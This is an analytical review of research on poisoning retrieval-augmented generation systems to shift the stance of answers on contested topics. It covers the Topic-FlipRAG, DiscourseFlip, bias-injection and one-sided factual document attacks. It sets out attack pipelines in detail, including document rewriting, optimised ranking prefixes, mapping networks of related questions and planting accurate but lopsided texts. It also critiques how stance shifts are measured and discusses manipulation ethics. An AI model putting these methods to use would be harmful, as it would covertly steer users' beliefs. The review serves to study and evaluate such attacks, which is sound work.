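FlippedRAG prepares its documents for one question, but people interested in an issue tend to ask several. In *Topic-FlipRAG*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to change the answers to all the questions someone might ask about a topic. They had GPT-4o write 40 questions for each ProCon.org topic and removed those that were too similar. For the topic "Is Binge-Watching Good for You?", one question was whether binge-watching is addictive or relaxing.

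For each topic, the attacker alters five documents that already favour the chosen side. A language model lists the main points the questions share and checks which of them each document leaves out or barely mentions. It then adds these points by replacing words, rewriting sentences and inserting short phrases. The edits can change at most about a fifth of the text, and a separate check ensures that the meaning stays close to the original.

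The editing stage also has to preserve the document's stance. When the editing model was not explicitly told to keep the stance, the documents drifted towards neutrality, presumably because the model writes in a balanced way by default. Gong and colleagues therefore tell it which side to favour in every round.

In the last stage, the attacker adds a ten-token prefix that raises the document's average relevance across all the questions. The attacker calculates this prefix on a public ranking model, without training a copy of the target's retriever. The attack is black-box for both the retriever and the generator.

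Gong and colleagues tested the attack with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as generators. To make the test harder, they chose the five documents on the attacker's side that were least relevant to the questions. With Contriever as the retriever, the share of the top three results that took the attacker's side still rose by 22 to 26 percentage points. On the binge-watching question, the clean system gave a balanced answer, while the poisoned one stressed either relaxation or addiction, depending on the attacker's aim.

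The reported ASV was 0.48 to 0.50, but about half of that was not due to the attack. Gong and colleagues count changes in stance in either direction, and the clean system's answers varied by 0.24 to 0.25 even when nothing had changed. Subtracting this baseline leaves 0.24 to 0.26. The same calculation gives 0.09 to 0.14 for PoisonedRAG and 0.04 to 0.10 for two attacks that use only optimised prefixes or passages.

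PoisonedRAG did much worse here than in the FlippedRAG comparison, but the two tests used different versions of it. Gong and colleagues added one randomly chosen question from the topic to the start of each existing document instead of writing new texts. Adding a question helps the attack mainly on that question, so this version was poorly suited to covering forty questions.

The number of questions one document can affect also depends on how similar the questions are. On ProCon.org, the average similarity between questions on a topic was about 0.7. Gong and colleagues also built 29 looser topics from MS-MARCO, with a similarity of about 0.5 and some 22 questions each. For these topics, the altered document entered the top 50 for only 18% of the questions, even though the attacker had white-box access to the ranking model. A generator given only three or five documents would rarely have received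 it. However, Gong and colleagues started from the lowest-ranked passage in each list, so a better choice of document might have entered the top 50 for more questions.

### Reaching questions about neighbouring subjects

An operator who expects manipulation on a sensitive subject can monitor questions about it or require neutral answers. *DiscourseFlip* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack built for this situation. It targets a network of questions about subjects connected to the main one, which the paper calls the root topic. For example, someone who wants people to believe that artificial intelligence is a stock-market bubble might influence answers about Microsoft shares, returns on investment and the dot-com crash, since users may never ask whether there is a bubble.

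The planted documents contain open arguments about the root topic, even though Gong and colleagues describe the method as attacking the neighbouring subjects instead. The writing model is instructed to write a persuasive paragraph for or against the root topic, and later rewrites must make the root topic the grammatical subject of every sentence. Each passage also mentions as many neighbouring subjects as possible. In the bubble example, the attacker might plant an essay with the thesis that AI shares are overvalued, with Microsoft's share price and the dot-com crash among its arguments. The search system could then retrieve the essay for a question about Microsoft.

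The attack is indirect in which questions it affects, although the planted text states its opinions directly. An ordinary attack on the root topic would plant similar opinions but tailor them to the root question, leaving answers to the neighbouring questions mostly unchanged.

The attacker may plant ten documents per root topic. Each can contain up to 500 tokens of persuasive text, and edits to improve its ranking can change up to 100 tokens. If $N$ is the network of questions and $S(p)$ the set of questions for which the document $p$ both enters the prompt and moves the answer to the attacker's side, the attacker tries to find the set of documents $P$ that maximises

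$$\frac{1}{|N|}\left|\bigcup_{p\in P}S(p)\right|$$

Two documents that change the same answer count only once, so each new document should cover questions that the earlier ones missed.

To plan this, the attacker's software maps the network. It links two subjects if searches for them return similar documents, or if a language model finds a causal or logical connection between them. It leaves out subjects on which the system's answers already take the attacker's side. The software then divides the map into small groups of related subjects and starts from the most central one.

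A language model drafts a passage for this group and tests it on another model, with the passage as the only context. If the answers take the attacker's side, the software adds a neighbouring group, rewrites the passage to cover both and tests it again. When the passage reaches its length limit, a last round of edits improves its ranking. All these tests run on the attacker's own models, so the attack does not need to query the target.

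Gong and colleagues tested 40 root topics from ProCon.org and Wikipedia's most heavily edited pages. GPT-5-mini expanded each topic into a network of about 146 subjects, with one question per subject. The knowledge base contained 679,402 passages cut from web pages that a commercial search engine returned for these questions. For each question, the retriever gave the generator five passages. The table shows the results with Llama-3.1-8B as the generator, first for attacks meant to push answers toward support and then for attacks meant to push them toward opposition.

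| Retriever | Attack | Questions that retrieved a planted document | Answers that moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | PoisonedRAG | 9% / 14% | 9% / 15% |
| BGE | Topic-FlipRAG | 20% / 24% | 9% / 13% |
| BGE | DiscourseFlip | 44% / 39% | 27% / 33% |
| DPR | PoisonedRAG | 4% / 8% | 6% / 9% |
| DPR | Topic-FlipRAG | 5% / 8% | 5% / 7% |
| DPR | DiscourseFlip | 23% / 21% | 14% / 17% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | PoisonedRAG | 1% / 1% | 4% / 5% |
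| Qwen3-Embedding | Topic-FlipRAG | 1% / 1% | 5% / 5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | DiscourseFlip | 16% / 13% | 12% / 14% |

In PoisonedRAG, the attacker argues about the root topic directly. Like DiscourseFlip, PoisonedRAG planted ten one-sided texts, but each began with the root question, and few of the other questions retrieved them. With BGE, DiscourseFlip shifted two to three times as many answers as PoisonedRAG, or four to five per planted document. With Qwen3-Embedding, it shifted about two per document.

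Some of these answers shifted even though no planted document was retrieved. Qwen3-Embedding retrieved one of PoisonedRAG's texts for about 1% of questions, yet 4% to 5% of the answers shifted towards the attacker's side. At least three or four percentage points in the last column must therefore be background variation, and DiscourseFlip's 12% to 14% with this retriever probably includes a similar amount.

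The generators were also unusually easy to influence. Gong and colleagues used versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B that other developers had altered to stop them refusing requests. The prompt told these models to treat the retrieved text as the absolute truth, even if it contradicted their prior knowledge. The answers of an assistant free to question its sources might have shifted less.

Planting more documents raised the ASV, which Gong and colleagues report as a percentage, from 14% with five documents to 25% with fifteen, but only to 29% with twenty. When the generator received nine documents instead of seven, the system retrieved a planted document for more questions, but the ASV fell from 20% to 18%, probably because the additional genuine documents diluted the planted ones.

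The attack worked best on sports, where 47% of the answers moved towards opposition, compared with 28% for politics. The sports topics had about a quarter as many passages in the knowledge base as the politics topics, so fewer passages competed with the planted documents. Some root topics, such as Joe Biden and LeBron James, are people rather than propositions, so opposition to them is close to the negative sentiment that Phantom is designed to produce, although DiscourseFlip needs neither a trigger nor access to the retriever.

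### Is it the choice of documents or their wording?

An attacker can influence an answer by getting more documents on their side into the prompt, or by making the documents more persuasive. Most of the attacks do both. The FlippedRAG comparison partly separates the two, because its methods differ in what they change. The figures are for Contriever and Llama-3-8B, with support first and opposition second, as before.

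| Method | What the attacker changes | Rise in the attacker's share of the top three | ASV |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlippedRAG | Adds a prefix to existing documents | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.70 / 0.70 |
| PoisonedRAG | Adds new texts that begin with the question | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.76 / 0.83 |
| Disinformation | Adds new texts by a language model | 0.26 / 0.21 | 0.43 / 0.33 |
| Disinformation with doubt | Also adds a sentence of doubt to opposing documents | 0.26 / 0.21 | 0.53 / 0.47 |
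| Doubt alone | Adds only the sentence of doubt | Not applicable | 0.40 / 0.17 |
| Planted instruction | Adds a command to take a side | Not applicable | 0.03 / 0.47 |

Suppose the generator did nothing but reflect the balance of the documents it received. If a share $s$ of them supported a proposition, its stance score would be $2s$, since the scale runs from 0 to 2. A change in the share would then change the score by

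$$\Delta\text{stance}=2\,\Delta s$$

The first three methods in the table come fairly close to this. Dividing the ASV by the rise in share gives 1.9 for FlippedRAG, 1.7 to 1.8 for PoisonedRAG and 1.6 for disinformation. For each place gained in the prompt, texts that a model wrote to persuade were no more effective than ordinary ProCon.org passages with a short prefix. This suggests that the choice of documents accounts for most of the effect.

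Results for the other retrievers support this, though less consistently. Across all 16 combinations of retriever, direction and ranking model that Chen and colleagues tested with Llama-3-8B, a larger rise in share generally went with a larger ASV (correlation about 0.83). But the ratio varied widely between combinations, and it averaged about 1.6 for attacks with a trained copy.

Wording has some effect of its own. Disinformation gained the same share of the top three with and without the added sentence of doubt, but the sentence raised the ASV by 0.10 for support and 0.14 for opposition. Doubt alone also moved answers, without promoting documents on the attacker's side. With 30 topics, a difference of 0.10 amounts to three answers moving by one step, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Chen and colleagues don't report a more direct test, which would give the generator the same three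 documents with and without the added text.

The wording seems to matter more when the attacker wants to cover many questions. Gong and colleagues ran Topic-FlipRAG with each of its two stages removed. This table gives the stance shifts after subtracting the clean system's variation.

| Version of Topic-FlipRAG | Rise in the attacker's share of the top three | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
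| Rewriting and prefix | 27 points | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Prefix only | 17 points | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Rewriting only | 8 points | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Rewriting a document raised it half as many places in the ranking as adding a prefix did, but shifted the answers almost as much. A likely reason is that a rewritten document addresses the points the user asks about, so the generator can use it in the answer. A prefix can get a document into the prompt even when the document's arguments don't fit the question well.

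With Llama-3.1-8B, but not Qwen2.5-7B, the two stages together also moved answers more than the sum of their separate effects. When Gong and colleagues altered the five most relevant documents instead of the five least relevant, the rise in share grew from about 27 to 37 points, and the shift with Llama-3.1-8B grew from 0.37 to 0.44.

DiscourseFlip's results on political topics are consistent with this. When Gong and colleagues left out the causal and logical links between subjects, about as many questions retrieved a planted document (34% instead of 33%), but the ASV fell from 30% to 24%. When they grouped the subjects in a simpler way, 41% of questions retrieved one, but the ASV was only 25%. Passages that combined unrelated subjects apparently got into more prompts but changed the side of the answer less often. Without the final edits for ranking, the retrieval rate halved to 16% and the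 ASV fell to 17%, so even persuasive passages need those edits to be retrieved often.

These last figures are only a rough guide. In this test, 53% of answers moved under the full attack, although the system retrieved a planted document for only 33% of questions. In the study's breakdown by domain, attacks aiming for opposition on political topics had the same retrieval rate, but only 28% of answers moved.

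## Is it an attack if every planted statement is true?

If an attacker can change which side an answer takes mainly by choosing what the generator reads, the planted documents don't have to be false. Someone who wants cars banned from city centres could add ten accurate articles about cleaner air and quieter streets that leave out lost trade and harder journeys for disabled residents. A fact-checker would have no reason to remove them, because every statement in them is true. One version of BadRAG already steered answers with selected facts, but it depended on trigger words and access to the retriever. Two later studies plant one-sided documents that need neither.

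### Picking one end of the debate

Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Bias Injection Attacks on RAG Databases and Sanitization Defenses*, describe an attacker who can only add passages to the knowledge base. This attacker knows the question they want to influence, but not the retriever's embedding model, the passages already in the knowledge base or the generator's parameters. The attack, which they call bias injection or epistemic bias injection, has four steps:

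1. A language model writes eight articles that answer the question from different viewpoints.
2. The attacker turns the articles into vectors with an embedding model of their own, and finds the direction in which the eight differ most. The statistical method for this is called principal component analysis.
3. The attacker chooses the article at one end of that line as a seed.
4. The language model writes ten more articles with the seed's stance and strength of opinion, and the attacker adds them to the knowledge base.

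The line found in the second step also serves as the measure of bias. If $\mathbf{E}$ holds the eight vectors as its rows and $f$ is the embedding model, the direction $\mathbf{u}$ and the polarisation score of a text $d$ are

$$\mathbf{u}=\underset{\|\mathbf{v}\|=1}{\arg\max}\ \mathrm{Var}(\mathbf{E}\mathbf{v}),\qquad \mathrm{PS}(d)=\mathbf{u}^{\top}f(d)$$

The effect of the attack is the distance between the scores of the answers with and without the planted passages:

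$$\Delta\mathrm{PS}=\big|\mathrm{PS}(a_{\text{attacked}})-\mathrm{PS}(a_{\text{clean}})\big|$$

The method works on any subject because it doesn't need text labeled as for or against. Without labels, though, it's less certain what the method measures. In a debate with two clear camps, the biggest difference among eight articles is probably their stance. But if four of them discuss economics and four discuss morality, the line may separate those topics instead.

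Wu and Saxena tested the attack on 452 open questions with a knowledge base of 4,662 Wikipedia pages, or about ten per question. The retriever returned five passages for each question. A single planted passage was nearly always retrieved, and five planted passages made up 92% to 93% of those returned, although the attacker had not tuned them to the retriever. Wu and Saxena had expected this because earlier work found that such retrievers tend to rank text written by language models higher. Another likely reason is that each planted article answers the exact question, while a Wikipedia page covers a whole subject.

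The table gives the average shift in the answers as a percentage of the average size of the clean answers' scores. Each cell has two figures, one for passages from each end of the line.

| Generator | One planted passage | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 79% / 100% | 132% / 179% | 140% / 178% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 67% / 92% | 125% / 203% | 132% / 203% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% / 36% | 115% / 185% | 122% / 201% |

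Wu and Saxena conclude that larger models are about as vulnerable as smaller ones. That fits the results for five and ten planted passages, but with one, GPT-4.1's answers shifted roughly half as much as the other models' answers. The prompt may have increased all the shifts, because it told the generator to form its own conclusion rather than summarise the passages. Answers from an assistant that lays out both sides might have shifted less.

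The percentages are relative to the clean score, so a small clean score makes any shift look large. The formula also doesn't place a neutral answer at zero, so a doubled score doesn't mean that an answer became twice as biased. On questions adapted from HotpotQA, five planted passages produced a shift of 454% from one end of the line, compared with 125% on the Wikipedia questions. In absolute terms, the HotpotQA shift was smaller, at about 0.06 compared with 0.08.

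### Were the planted documents accurate?

Wu and Saxena say that their passages are factually correct and that they instructed the writing model to make them so. But in the prompt they print, they ask only for a persuasive article that matches the seed's stance and intensity, and don't mention accuracy.

Their evidence comes from WikiCheck, software that checks single sentences against Wikipedia. It reached no verdict on 68% to 69% of the sentences in planted passages and 71% of those in genuine ones. Among the sentences it could check, it marked 73% to 79% as supported in the planted passages and 63% in the genuine ones. It therefore confirmed only about a quarter of all the planted sentences. Its verdicts are also weak evidence of truth, because it rejected more than a third of the checkable sentences in the genuine passages, which came from Wikipedia itself. It still matters to operators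 that this fact-checker could not pick out the planted passages.

In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 588 short documents from the arguments on ProCon.org, seven for each side of 42 topics. Two human annotators independently read 252 of them, three for each side of each topic. They checked whether the ProCon passages supplied with each document supported all its verifiable claims, and whether the document clearly took the intended side. All 252 passed after flagged documents were reviewed and disagreements were resolved.

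None of the 252 checked documents failed, so probably no more than about five of the other 336 would fail the same check. But Yang and colleagues report only the final verdicts, so we don't know how often the annotators objected at first. "Supported by the source" is also a lower standard than "true". If a ProCon passage repeats a campaigner's misleading statistic, a document that copies it passes. Even so, this is a much better test of the truthful case than Wu and Saxena's.

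### From two documents per topic to seven

Yang and colleagues wrote five questions for each topic, 210 in all, and built separate knowledge bases in which the planted documents were either all pro or all con. The rest of the collection was mostly unrelated text from Natural Questions. At the highest poisoning level, the 294 planted documents made up just over 0.5% of the collection, but an average of 18.9% of the ProCon documents on each topic. The planted documents contained no triggers, commands or optimised strings.

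Claude Opus 4.8 generated the answers, receiving five documents per question. A judge model scored each answer +1 for support, 0 for neutral and −1 for opposition, and the table gives the average scores.

| Planted documents per topic | Average share of the topic's ProCon documents | Planted in support | Planted in opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | +0.043 | +0.043 |
| 2 | 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
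| 4 | 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 5 | 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 7 | 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

Each increase in the number of planted documents moved the answers further. Seven supporting documents per topic raised the average by 0.33 compared with the clean system, as if a third of the answers had moved one step, for instance from neutral to support. The result for two documents, the smallest number, is less convincing. The 95% interval for two supporting documents (0.014 to 0.215) includes the clean system's score of 0.043, although Yang and colleagues stress that all eight averages differ clearly from zero.

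Planted documents were in the minority even in the prompt. At the highest dose, they averaged 1.7 of the five retrieved documents in the supporting test and 1.4 in the opposing test. If the generator's answers matched the overall stance of its documents, as they roughly did in the FlippedRAG comparison, and the planted documents replaced a balanced mixture, the score would rise by $1.743/5\approx0.35$ or fall by $1.424/5\approx0.28$. The measured changes were 0.33 and 0.37, which are close enough to support the earlier finding that the choice of documents accounts for most of the effect.

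The other four generators faced only the highest dose, so the evidence that the effect grows with the dose comes from Claude alone.

| Generator | Planted in support | Planted in opposition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.373 | −0.325 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.370 | −0.424 | 0.79 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.435 | −0.353 | 0.79 |
| Llama-4-Maverick-17B | +0.495 | −0.314 | 0.81 |
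| Gemma-4-31B | +0.318 | −0.095 | 0.41 |

Yang and colleagues measured a clean score only for Claude, so the fairest comparison is the last column, which shows the difference between the two poisoned versions. That difference doesn't depend on which way a model leaned beforehand. Gemma moved about half as far as the others, perhaps because it resisted the opposing documents or because it already leaned towards support.

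These models date from 2025 and 2026, so the weakness also affects recent systems. But the prompt required them to answer only from the documents, in three to five sentences, without refusing or calling the evidence insufficient. A model that could add arguments from memory, or point out that its sources all agreed, could have corrected the imbalance.

### When does advocacy become manipulation?

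One could accept all these results and still deny that they show an attack. The argument runs as follows:

1. A contested question has no accepted answer, so an answer that takes one side is not an error.
2. Every planted document is accurate, so the system reads nothing false.
3. Anyone may publish accurate arguments for their own side.
4. If every step is legitimate and the result contains no error, nobody has attacked anything.

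The first premise follows from the definition of a contested question. It shows that taking a side isn't a mistake, but an answer can still mislead about the state of the debate. A user who reads three reasons for a ban and none against may conclude that there are no serious objections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists understating an option's disadvantages among the tactics for influencing a choice after honest reasons have failed. Omitting the disadvantages understates them without a false sentence, so accurate documents can still create a false impression.

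The third premise is hard to reject in a free society. The fourth is the weakest, because legitimate acts can add up to an illegitimate one, as when a citizen votes ten times in the same election.

The remaining question is what turns publishing into manipulation. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, distinguishes manipulation from coercion and rational persuasion, and asks why manipulation seems morally problematic when rational persuasion doesn't. This case is harder to judge than planting a lie because a set of accurate articles looks like rational persuasion.

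Suppose a user asks, "Should cities ban private cars from their centres?" The knowledge base could favour a ban for any of three reasons. A campaign group may have published forty honest articles under its own name. A bicycle-courier company may have published the same articles under the names of eight residents' associations it invented. Or nobody planted anything, and the operator built the knowledge base from an environmental magazine's archive. The user may get the same answer in each case.

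| Possible test | Campaign group | Company under several names | Lopsided from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does someone intend to mislead? | No | Yes | No |
| Does someone hide who is speaking? | No | Yes | No |
| Is there a large volume from one source? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the answer depart from the balance of evidence? | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

Judging by intent gives the verdicts most people would probably want. The philosopher Robert Noggle defines manipulation by the influencer's intentions, and Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers his definition the most significant recent attempt. *Interpersonal Manipulation*, which rejects this view, describes it as a theory of trickery in which manipulators try to make people violate what the manipulators themselves regard as the norms of belief, desire or emotion. The company fits this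 description because it wants users to be swayed by an agreement among residents that it knows is fictitious, whereas the campaign group offers reasons that it accepts itself.

An operator cannot see intentions, and a sincere campaigner could publish the same article as a cynical one. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, make a similar point about judging whether a decision-maker meant to be neutral. An operator can sometimes infer intent from the text, as with the machine-made prefixes in FlippedRAG, which are of no use to a human reader. The articles in the two studies above contain no such clue.

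Concealment is easier to establish, and it shows a flaw in applying the second premise to the company. Every sentence in the forty articles may be true, but the bylines are false and give the impression that eight independent groups agree. A fact-checker that examines only the text would miss this.

The search system can also conceal a text's source. Yang and colleagues gave the generator the body of each document without its title, which might have shown where the text came from. A system built this way would drop the campaign group's name even though the group had printed it openly. Manipulation also doesn't have to involve hiding anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia's list includes making people feel guilty about their preference, which the target may notice.

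The method works partly because a retriever scores each document separately, whereas a person who finds forty leaflets from one group on a table counts them as one voice. Volume is a weaker reason to call the method wrong, because no sensible limit on the number of documents separates advocates from attackers. Four documents per topic were enough to move Claude's answers clearly in both directions, and a small charity may well have published four articles.

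Of these tests, only departure from the balance of evidence assesses the answer itself, so it can show whether the environmental magazine's archive has produced a lopsided answer. That would be a fault in the answer, but nobody would have manipulated anyone. The test also needs a standard of balance. Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, propose comparing the opinions in the system's output with the spread of opinion in the whole knowledge base, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one distribution has to change to become the other. On seller forums and hotel reviews, their system reduced this distance by 18% to 48%, and human evaluators preferred its responses 79.2% of the time.

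This is a sensible standard for hotel reviews, because the user wants to know the guests' opinions. But it offers little protection against planted documents, because they become part of the distribution. After the company has added its forty articles, an answer that is more favourable to the ban matches the knowledge base better. The operator would have to use the distribution from before the planting or count authors instead of documents, and the company could defeat an author count by using false names.

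The best test of conduct seems to be whether someone hid how many independent voices were behind the statements. The campaign group passes this test and the company fails it, and an investigator can establish concealment from evidence without having to infer motives. An operator can't use the test to determine whether an answer is lopsided, because the campaign group's forty articles can crowd out the other side as effectively as the company's.

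The two studies don't distinguish attacks from sincere advocacy in their experiments. Wu and Saxena look for passages that are highly relevant, lean further to one side than the genuine ones and don't stand out to a detector. A sincere and forceful article can meet all three conditions. Yang and colleagues mention an attacker's purpose in their definition of "stance poisoning", but they measure the effect of the documents, which would be the same if an honest advocate had written them. Both studies' results therefore apply to ordinary advocacy as much as to attacks.

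### Is there a neutral answer to compare with?

The main objection to this research is that nobody can say an answer has become biased without knowing what an unbiased one would look like. Fisher and colleagues argue that political neutrality is impossible in principle, because a moderate view is also a political position and declining to take a position implicitly favours the stronger side. Giving opposing views equal space can make a less credible view appear as well supported as its rival, which they call "both-sidesism".

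This objection has some merit when applied to the scores above. A score of zero on Yang and colleagues' scale means that supportive and opposing answers cancel out across 210 questions, so a system could score zero by answering half the questions with one-sided support and half with one-sided opposition. Yang and colleagues say that a score near zero doesn't prove that the answers are balanced. There is also no reason why the better arguments should divide evenly between support and opposition across 42 topics.

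Researchers who measure the shift from the clean system can reply that they don't need a neutral point. They compare the answers the same system gives with and without the planted documents, which shows how far the documents moved the answer even if the clean system was already biased.

Planting in both directions makes this reply stronger. Let $s_+$ be the average score with supporting documents, $s_-$ the score with opposing ones and $x$ the right score, whatever that may be. Then

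$$\max\big(|s_+-x|,\ |s_--x|\big)\ \ge\ \frac{s_+-s_-}{2}$$

For Claude, the right-hand side is about 0.35, so whatever the right score is, at least one of the two poisoned systems must miss it by that much or more.

New arguments ought to change an answer, so a critic could respond that there is no single right score. That would be a good defence of documents that contribute something new, but Yang and colleagues' documents mostly don't. Their verifiable claims come from ProCon passages, and the knowledge base already contained ProCon material on every topic. Someone who has already weighed an argument has no reason to give it more weight after reading it again in different words. Simple deduplication software would not have solved the problem, since no two planted documents were near copies.

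However, a shift shows that someone can control the answer, not that it has become worse. If residents and shopkeepers added accurate articles to the environmental magazine's archive, answers about the car ban would differ greatly from the clean system's and probably be fairer. The formula for an attack's effect would still give this correction a high score.

Researchers therefore need some view of what a good answer contains, even an imperfect one, before they can call a shift harmful. Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree. People who disagree about the ideal answer on car bans may still agree that an answer mentioning the main objections is closer to the ideal than an answer that omits them all.

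An attacker can also benefit when an answer gives both sides equal space. Wu and Saxena suggest, without testing it, that someone could plant passages with conflicting views to make a system vague or indecisive. If the evidence on a question favours one side and the clean answer reflects this, an attacker could add accurate but minor points for the other side until the answer became neutral. A score based on distance from zero would count this as an improvement, but a comparison with the clean system would show the change.

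## How is a shift in stance measured, and do readers change their minds?

A judge model scores stance by labelling each answer as against, neutral or in favour. Chen and colleagues and Gong and colleagues number these labels from 0 to 2, while Yang and colleagues number them from −1 to +1. Adjacent labels are one point apart on both scales, so a mean shift of 0.3 is the same size on either.

Three labels are too few to capture some changes that matter to a reader. Suppose an answer about banning cars from city centres gives five reasons for the ban and one against. If planted documents make the system drop the one objection, the answer probably keeps its label, so the measured shift is zero.

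### How reliable are the labels?

Chen and colleagues used the large open model Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, as did Gong and colleagues for Topic-FlipRAG. For DiscourseFlip, Gong and colleagues used qwen-plus, a commercial model from the same family. Both groups say they chose Qwen2.5-72B because they expected its size to make it accurate. Neither group reports comparing the judge's labels with human readers' labels, although Shafran and colleagues did this for refusals.

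Random errors would make the average shift look smaller. If the judge picks a label at random for a share $e$ of the answers, the measured shift is $(1-e)$ times the true one, so with 10% random labels a shift of 0.50 would be measured as 0.45. For a weak attack, the same errors would inflate the share of answers that seem to have moved, since a random label often differs from the label from before the attack.

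Consistent errors are more worrying. A judge that mistakes emphatic language for support would register a change of stance when an answer had only become more enthusiastic. Gong and colleagues measure the sentiment and stance of the planted documents with separate models, but they don't test whether an answer's tone affects its stance label.

A judge model might also rate answers from its own model family differently. Yang and colleagues avoid this by using a judge from a different family than the generator. The Topic-FlipRAG experiments paired a Qwen judge with a Qwen generator and a Llama generator. The shifts were nearly the same (about 0.25), so there is no sign that sharing a family made a difference there.

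### Five answers, scored twice

Chen and colleagues' average stance variation (ASV) has a simple formula. If $x_i$ is the score of the clean answer to question $i$, $x_i'$ the score of the poisoned answer and $n$ the number of questions, then

$$\mathrm{ASV}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}d\,(x_i'-x_i)$$

where $d$ is 1 if the attacker wants support and −1 if the attacker wants opposition. Their success rate counts every answer that moves towards the attacker's side once, whether it moves one step or two.

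The table shows three invented outcomes for an attacker who wants support on five questions.

| | Clean | One reversal | Two slight shifts | Mixed movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Question 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Question 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Question 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Question 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| ASV | | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Success rate | | 20% | 40% | 60% |
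| Mean change in either direction | | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The ASV is 0.4 in all three outcomes. In the first, one answer has switched sides and the other four are unchanged. In the second, two answers have moved by one label, and none has switched sides. In the third, three answers have moved towards support, and one that already supported the proposition has become neutral.

Reading the ASV together with the success rate gives a better picture. Let $M$ be the success rate, $F$ the share of answers that move two steps towards the attacker's side, and $B$ the average number of steps per question in the wrong direction. Then

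$$\mathrm{ASV}=M+F-B$$

If the ASV is higher than the success rate, some answers must have reversed completely. If it is lower, some answers must have moved away from the attacker's side.

Applying this to the 30 topics in the FlippedRAG comparison shows differences that the averages hide. When PoisonedRAG pushed for opposition, 20 answers moved in that direction, by a net total of 25 steps, so at least five of them went from support to opposition. When the planted instruction was to support a proposition, eight answers moved towards support, but the ASV was only 0.03, a net total of about one step, so other answers must have moved at least seven steps the other way. Either the instruction backfired on some topics or the answers varied for unrelated reasons.

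One DiscourseFlip result looks odd by the same arithmetic. With Qwen3-8B as the generator and BGE as the retriever, 27% of answers moved towards support, but Gong and colleagues report an ASV of only 7.5%. Unless that number is a misprint, the other answers moved away from support by a total of at least 12 steps per 100 questions.

### What is the percentage a percentage of?

Chen and colleagues summarise their results as a 50% shift in the opinion polarity of the answers, which matches the average ASV of 0.50 in their results by theme. But the stance scale runs from 0 (opposition) to 2 (support), so a shift of 0.50 is a quarter of the full range, and it doesn't mean that half the answers changed sides.

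An ASV of 0.50 can be a larger shift than it looks, because an answer that already takes the attacker's side can't move any further. If the clean answers average 1, the highest possible ASV is 1, and 0.50 is half of that. In the five-answer example, the clean average is 0.8, so the highest possible ASV is 1.2, and the attacker has achieved a third of it. Two attacks with the same ASV may therefore have achieved very different shares of the possible shift.

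The DiscourseFlip results are harder to convert because Gong and colleagues report ASV as a percentage without explaining what 100% stands for. Their 25.6% for Llama-3.1-8B with BGE is a shift of 0.26 if 100% means one step on the scale, or 0.51 if it means the whole scale. Only the larger figure would be close to FlippedRAG's 0.70.

Gong and colleagues also score how efficiently an attacker uses the planted documents. If $r$ is the number of answers moved per document, the score is

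$$\max\big(0,\ 1-e^{1-r}\big)\times100\%$$

which is zero when each document moves one answer or fewer, and levels off quickly after that. The 97.7% that DiscourseFlip reached with BGE corresponds to 4.75 answers per document, and the 53.7% it reached with Qwen3-Embedding to 1.8. The score makes the first result look less than twice as good as the second, although each document moved more than two and a half times as many answers. PoisonedRAG scored zero with Qwen3-Embedding even though some 4.5% of the answers moved, because that was fewer than one per document.

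### A higher rank is not always enough

FlippedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG also measure the ranking attack success rate, which is the share of altered documents that rise in the ranking. A document that climbs from 900th place to 800th counts as a success, although the generator receives only the top three.

Altered documents can rise in the ranking without reaching the top results. In Topic-FlipRAG's test on MS-MARCO, 99% of them rose, by 521 places on average, but few reached the top 50. With FlippedRAG and the Qwen3-Embedding-4B retriever, about 55% of the altered documents rose when the attacker was promoting the supporting stance, but the attacker's share of the top three results grew by only 11 percentage points.

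For DiscourseFlip, Gong and colleagues use the same name for a much stricter measure, the share of questions for which at least one planted document enters the prompt. DiscourseFlip's 44% with BGE may therefore reflect a more effective attack on the ranking than another study's 55%, and the two figures can't be compared directly. Chen and colleagues and Gong and colleagues also report the change in the attacker's share of the top three. This is more informative than the number of documents that rose, because it describes what the generator receives.

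### Neutral answers, refusals and forced choices

An answer scored as "neutral" may set out both sides fairly, say only that opinions differ, or discuss the history of the subject without taking a position. An attack that turns the first kind of answer into the second makes it much less useful without changing its score.

Removing the neutral label would create a different problem by making small changes look like complete reversals. The judge would have to label a nearly balanced answer as either for or against, and one extra argument could then switch the label. The instructions to the generator can have a similar effect. The Topic-FlipRAG prompt asked for a concise answer, which leaves less room for both sides than the comprehensive answer the DiscourseFlip prompt requested.

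Researchers also have to decide whether a shift to neutral counts as a success. When the DiscourseFlip software tests a draft document, its judge accepts only clearly biased answers and classes neutral ones as weak. But in the published results, Gong and colleagues count any movement in the attacker's direction, including a move from opposition to neutral. The published share of shifted answers is therefore higher than the share that would pass the test used on drafts.

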